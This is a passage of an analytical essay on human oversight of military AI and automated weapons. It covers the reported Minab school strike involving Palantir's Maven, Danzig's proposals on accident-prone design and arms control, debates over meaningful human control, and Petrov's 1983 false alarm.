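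Neither result transfers easily to combat. A survey can't reproduce the fear of an incoming missile or the boredom of a long watch. In an experiment, the machine must also be wrong often enough for researchers to measure how people respond, whereas a Patriot crew might see one false track in an entire war.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

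American forces had used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield intelligence. Maven is a decision-support system, so a person still makes the formal decision to strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The newsletter's headline goes further than the findings it describes, which list flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as causes alongside over-reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting, gives more detail. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main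 military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If these reports are right, some staff were counting on a check that Palantir says was not its job. Maven may not have caused the original error, since an analyst looking up the site in the main database without it would presumably have found the same outdated entry. But it may have given people a reason not to look any further. A few minutes with a recent satellite photograph might have been enough to catch the mistake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so there may have been little time to check each one, although planners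 could have reviewed many of them before the war.

The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of this. It opened an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and Newsweek reported that it had not released its findings by 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell what that person looked at before approving the strike, or for how long.

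## What should militaries rely on besides a human check?

The database entry that labelled the Minab school a military site was years old at the time of the strike. Danzig's recommendations suit mistakes like this one, which people make long before an operator sees a target. In the executive summary that CNAS published, he asks the American military to shift some of its energy from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wants it to design systems that limit the damage from a failure and recover from it, and to work with its opponents on the risks they share. These measures could help even if the operator doesn't notice the mistake.

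### Planning and design

Danzig wants planners to presume that accidents, emergent effects and sabotage will happen. For a ship's crew, this could mean practising both how to avoid firing at a friendly aircraft and what to do after it happens. The officer in charge on the *Gettysburg* was slow to order a ceasefire. A rehearsed rule to halt all firing after any radio call to stop would have come too late to save the first jet, but it could protect the next one. However, an enemy who learned of the rule could make the same call.

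Militaries have to design AI systems for safety early. Danzig cites the insecurity of digital networks as evidence that regaining control of a technology after a country depends on it is extremely costly and perhaps impossible.

A poorly designed fallback can itself cause an accident. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), the ship had been using its new touch-screen steering system in a backup manual mode, which let other stations take over the steering on their own. Control moved to another station by accident, the crew became confused, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made their errors more likely.

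One safeguard Danzig recommended, in comments to Breaking Defense, is a built-in off switch. The programmers of Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, set it to shut down after a certain time. DARPA's Safe Genes programme was working on something similar for altered DNA, such as inserted genes that suppress the others when triggered by a particular enzyme. Unlike a human check, a timer works even if nobody is watching. But it only limits how long a fault can last, and Stuxnet had spread to computers far outside Iran before its time ran out.

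Switching off isn't always safe, either. Malware that stops running does no further harm, but a missile battery that shuts down during an attack leaves the air base undefended. The battery's designers might instead give it a reduced mode in which it fires only at ballistic missiles. In 2003 this mode would have saved the British Tornado, which the Patriot mistook for an anti-radiation missile, but not Nathan White, because the false track that led to his death was of a ballistic missile. It would also have left the battery unable to defend itself against real anti-radiation missiles.

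Danzig also wants the military to make much more use of red teams, groups of outsiders who look for ways a plan or system could fail, because insiders tend to share the same assumptions. His report reproduces a checklist by Jason Matheny, who was then director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Before starting a programme, Matheny wanted answers to six sets of questions, paraphrased here:

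1. How long would a major rival need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group need, if it had the resources al-Qaeda had in the early 2000s?
2. If someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, would we regret having developed it? What advantage would we keep after a competitor caught up?
3. How could foreign intelligence services misread the programme, and how could we make that less likely?
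4. Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
5. Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
6. What could a red team do to help answer these questions, and whose opinion would we especially respect?

These questions are mostly about rivals and thieves. The one about foreign intelligence deals with misunderstanding, which is a kind of accident, but none deals with the operator. They are useful because someone has to answer them before the agency has spent much money, when cancelling is still cheap. By contrast, the Army knew an early Patriot interface was faulty but gave it to soldiers anyway because it had already paid for it.

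The checklist has no threshold for stopping, though, so an official who expects to regret a leak can still go ahead on the grounds that a rival will build the same thing anyway. The fifth question is also harder to answer well for AI than for aircraft, because a thief with enough computers can use a stolen trained model without first having to build it, as they would with stolen plans for a stealth bomber.

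### The nuclear model

Danzig takes nuclear weapons as his model, from the physical controls on warheads to the treaties between the countries that own them. Freedberg writes that two nuclear bombs once fell on North Carolina by accident and did not detonate. Nobody could have vetoed an explosion while they were falling, so preventing one depended on the bombs' design and on luck. Freedberg also mentions a test at Bikini Atoll that exposed more than 600 people to dangerous radiation because the Americans had underestimated its yield. People kept making mistakes with nuclear weapons, so the useful precedent is the effort to keep those mistakes from becoming catastrophes.

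Danzig thinks arms control made the world safer on balance, though he concedes that it took laborious negotiation and extensive verification, and that the results were imperfect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. Treaties are probably only part of the reason, since nuclear weapons are very expensive and many countries could rely on an ally's.

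Danzig told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easy to contain compared with AI and gene editing, because nuclear weapons can't think for themselves, copy themselves or change the code that controls them. Limits on AI are also harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could hardly confirm that a drone needs a person's approval before it fires, because its owner could change that with a software update after the inspectors left. The article adds that nobody uses a nuclear weapon to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas commanders depend on computers for the information behind their decisions.

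### What Danzig added in 2025

In July 2025 RAND, a research organisation on whose board Danzig sits, published his paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security*. Its main argument, as he explained it to ChinaTalk, is that AI can automate both attacking and defending software, and that whoever uses it first gets a large but short-lived advantage. When discussing the paper in that interview, he offered no new way to make human approval work, and mainly repeated his older doubts about human oversight.

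Some of Danzig's other proposals could improve oversight indirectly. He wants deep expertise on AI at senior levels of government, a working knowledge of it among ordinary officers, and closer ties with the companies that build it. He argues that a company that works closely with the Pentagon can ask for reassurance about how its models will be used, while a company that just sells them can't see how they are used. He is also interested in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, and mentions a DARPA experiment that used them to protect helicopters against a red team's cyberattacks. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of coding error without an operator's help, but it can't show that the specification was right. Software that applied the Patriot's overly broad criteria perfectly would still have misclassified the Tornado.

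Danzig's call for the Pentagon to hurry is in tension with his 2018 warning that the pursuit of superiority raises the risk of accidents. He could reply that people who start early learn how a system fails before they depend on it. That is a good argument for experimenting early, but a weaker one for early use in combat, where a short-lived advantage gives commanders a reason to skip testing.

### Keeping the human and adding protections

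Others share much of Danzig's worry but treat the human check as something to build on. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for a report. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a concern among NTI's advisers that keeping a human in the loop of nuclear command "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because new technologies can make the information that people base their decisions on less reliable. The report presents the range of the experts' answers and does not claim a consensus.

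An enemy can also attack the human directly, a danger that the NTI report identifies but Danzig's comparison with two-factor identification leaves out. Phones and apps leave traces that reveal where people go and whom they meet. AI can sort those traces, pick out the staff of a nuclear force, and send each of them a tailored deception or threat that only the recipient sees. Shaw and colleagues worry that this could degrade the work of a whole organisation. The human in the loop therefore needs protecting, along with the sensors and the software.

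DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants to keep human control but stop talking about the loop, partly because nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the system is the whole car, but on the loop if the system is only the part that manages speed. He also objects that a person counts as in the loop even if they press "fire" whenever a red light comes on, or are asleep at the controls.

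DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with meaningful human control, a term that became common in debates on autonomous weapons after 2014. He compares four earlier definitions, three of which require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli drops this requirement, arguing that it conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy. He proposes that control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise control by designing and testing a system, operating it, or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another.

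This fits Danzig's emphasis on design better than a rule that a human must approve the final action. It also answers the objection that people can't control a machine that processes far more data than they can. DiNapoli replies that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument.

DiNapoli's argument is weak on what counts as understanding a system. He writes that there is no meaningful control if a system's developers don't understand how it produces its output. But he also suggests that extensive testing can supply enough understanding, as Kepler understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. Good test results are weaker evidence in war than in astronomy, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers missed. An operator also differs from a conductor, who can hear the wrong notes, because the operator may not see the software's errors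 until after it has fired.

### Taking the human out

If the human check does little, as Danzig argues, one could conclude that the military should sometimes remove it. The best case for removing it is the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its operator may have only moments to approve a target. A former operator, quoted by DiNapoli, said the job was approaching "the limits of what humans can react to". The legal scholar Brian Cox argues that humans make the real targeting decision even when the system runs without an operator, because the engineers who wrote the software built their judgment into it.

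The earlier worked example shows when removing the human check makes sense. Out of 1,000 recommendations, ten are wrong, and a hurried reviewer catches one of them. Suppose the reviewer also blocks 1% of the 990 correct ones, or about ten. The check then prevents one wrong shot but causes about ten missed ones, so it is worth having only if a wrong shot is more than ten times as bad as a missed one. That is probably true for air strikes on buildings, because hitting a school is a catastrophe and a wrongly blocked strike can usually go ahead the next day. It may not be true when defending a barracks against mortar rounds, because each missed round can kill people and a burst fired at nothing may do little harm.

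The human is equally unhelpful in both cases, so Danzig's doubt about the human check isn't enough to decide whether to keep it. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic raised the issue in the title of a 2022 essay, *What's Wrong With Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* In a sentence DiNapoli quotes, she points out that testers evaluate such systems with their operators in place. They could presumably also test a system without its operator and keep whichever arrangement does better.

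Danzig's doubts about human operators are a reason to remove them, but he has good reason to hesitate. If an opaque system will fail in ways that no test has revealed, a comparison based on tests will make it look better than it will be in war. The case for removing the operator is fairly strong for C-RAM, which has one narrow job and targets shells that fly along predictable paths, and much weaker for a system that chooses buildings to bomb.

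Militaries also face pressure to remove people for speed alone. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli objects that an appeal to military advantage could justify dropping almost any restraint in war.

### Could Petrov do it again?

Stanislav Petrov is the best counterexample to the claim that a human check does little. He was on duty in September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that ground radar would have detected real missiles as they came over the horizon, but it showed nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

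Petrov had a second source of information and a little time, and each would have been useless without the other. Suppose an officer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that an attack is real, and that radar detects 90% of real attacks once the missiles are above the horizon. Before then, a blank radar screen leaves the chance at 50%. Afterwards, a blank screen lowers it to about 9%. An officer who has to decide before the radar could detect the missiles gets no benefit from it, however good it is.

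Governments can preserve these conditions. They can keep satellites and radar separate, and show officers what each has detected before any software combines the two. American early warning has long relied on a version of this principle, called dual phenomenology, under which two physically different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities of new technology, so AI could help as well as harm. Time is harder to protect, because better software cannot lengthen a missile's flight. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast takes much less than the 30 minutes in Danzig's example of a president deciding whether to retaliate.

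Scharre says that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Its programmers could have told it to wait for the radar. But Petrov could doubt the satellites even though no one had foreseen this particular fault. He later said that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only a handful of missiles. In the 2025 interview, Danzig accepts that one can argue a president's intuition about whether an attack makes sense, which is a similar kind of judgment, still matters.

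Petrov was a duty officer who decided what to tell his superiors, and he did not have the final say over Soviet missiles. His case is a good reason to have sceptical people where raw warnings come in. It is weaker evidence for the value of a leader who approves a launch after others have interpreted the data.

### Someone to hold responsible

Catching errors is only one reason to want a person involved. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whose work DiNapoli draws on, list nine roles for a human in the loop, including slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and providing someone to hold liable. Danzig's claim about safety doesn't challenge most of these roles. He may, however, undercount the safety benefit of slowing things down, because a person who never spots an error can still delay a retaliation long enough for better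 information to arrive.

Accountability is a reason to keep people involved, but that doesn't mean the operator should answer for a mistake. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. A news report that DiNapoli quotes found that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering system had faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled. If a military keeps an operator mainly to have someone to punish, the designers have less reason to fix the interface.

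DiNapoli instead proposes tracing the error to its source. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone misidentified a yellow hat as blue, the designers and testers may be. If it could not distinguish the two colours and nobody had told the commander, the fault may lie with the people who trained the operators. This approach is fairer than blaming whoever pressed the button, but it works only if the military keeps good records and lets investigators see them.

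DiNapoli wants humans involved mainly for moral reasons. He thinks AI may come to apply the laws of war more accurately than people do. But he imagines a drone that lawfully attacks a group of fighters and kills some nearby civilians, when a person might have waited one more block and spared them all. Someone persuaded by this can accept everything Danzig says about accidents and still want a human to decide.

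### What rivals have agreed to

Danzig calls cooperation with opponents the most demanding of his recommendations. He wants agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. These could help in his example of a cyberattack that might be a malfunction, but only if the victim believes the claim that it was an accident, which a deliberate attacker could also make. An off switch might make the claim credible, because a government whose malware had escaped could give the victim the code that disables it. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do that.

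In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the much simpler principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision, so a leader could honour it while relying entirely on software for warning of an attack. An American policy framework from the same year had broader wording. According to DiNapoli, it prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions.

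The pledge is still worth having, because it rules out letting a machine launch weapons by itself. But it was probably easy to make, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a computer. It is therefore little evidence of whether the two countries would agree to something harder, such as telling each other about accidents that expose a weakness.

Talks on conventional weapons have moved slowly. Experts from many governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but according to DiNapoli, states have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control. In 2018 Austria proposed banning autonomous weapons that lack such control. States also disagree on whether any rules should be binding.

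The United States has long rejected "human control" as the standard. In 2024 it told the UN that the key issue was making sure machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. DiNapoli thinks this means human control in different words, which suggests that negotiators could find wording both sides accept. Verification would be a bigger obstacle because inspectors could not rely on what they saw of a drone's software. Accident reporting might be an easier place to start, since two navies can set up a hotline without inspecting each other's code.
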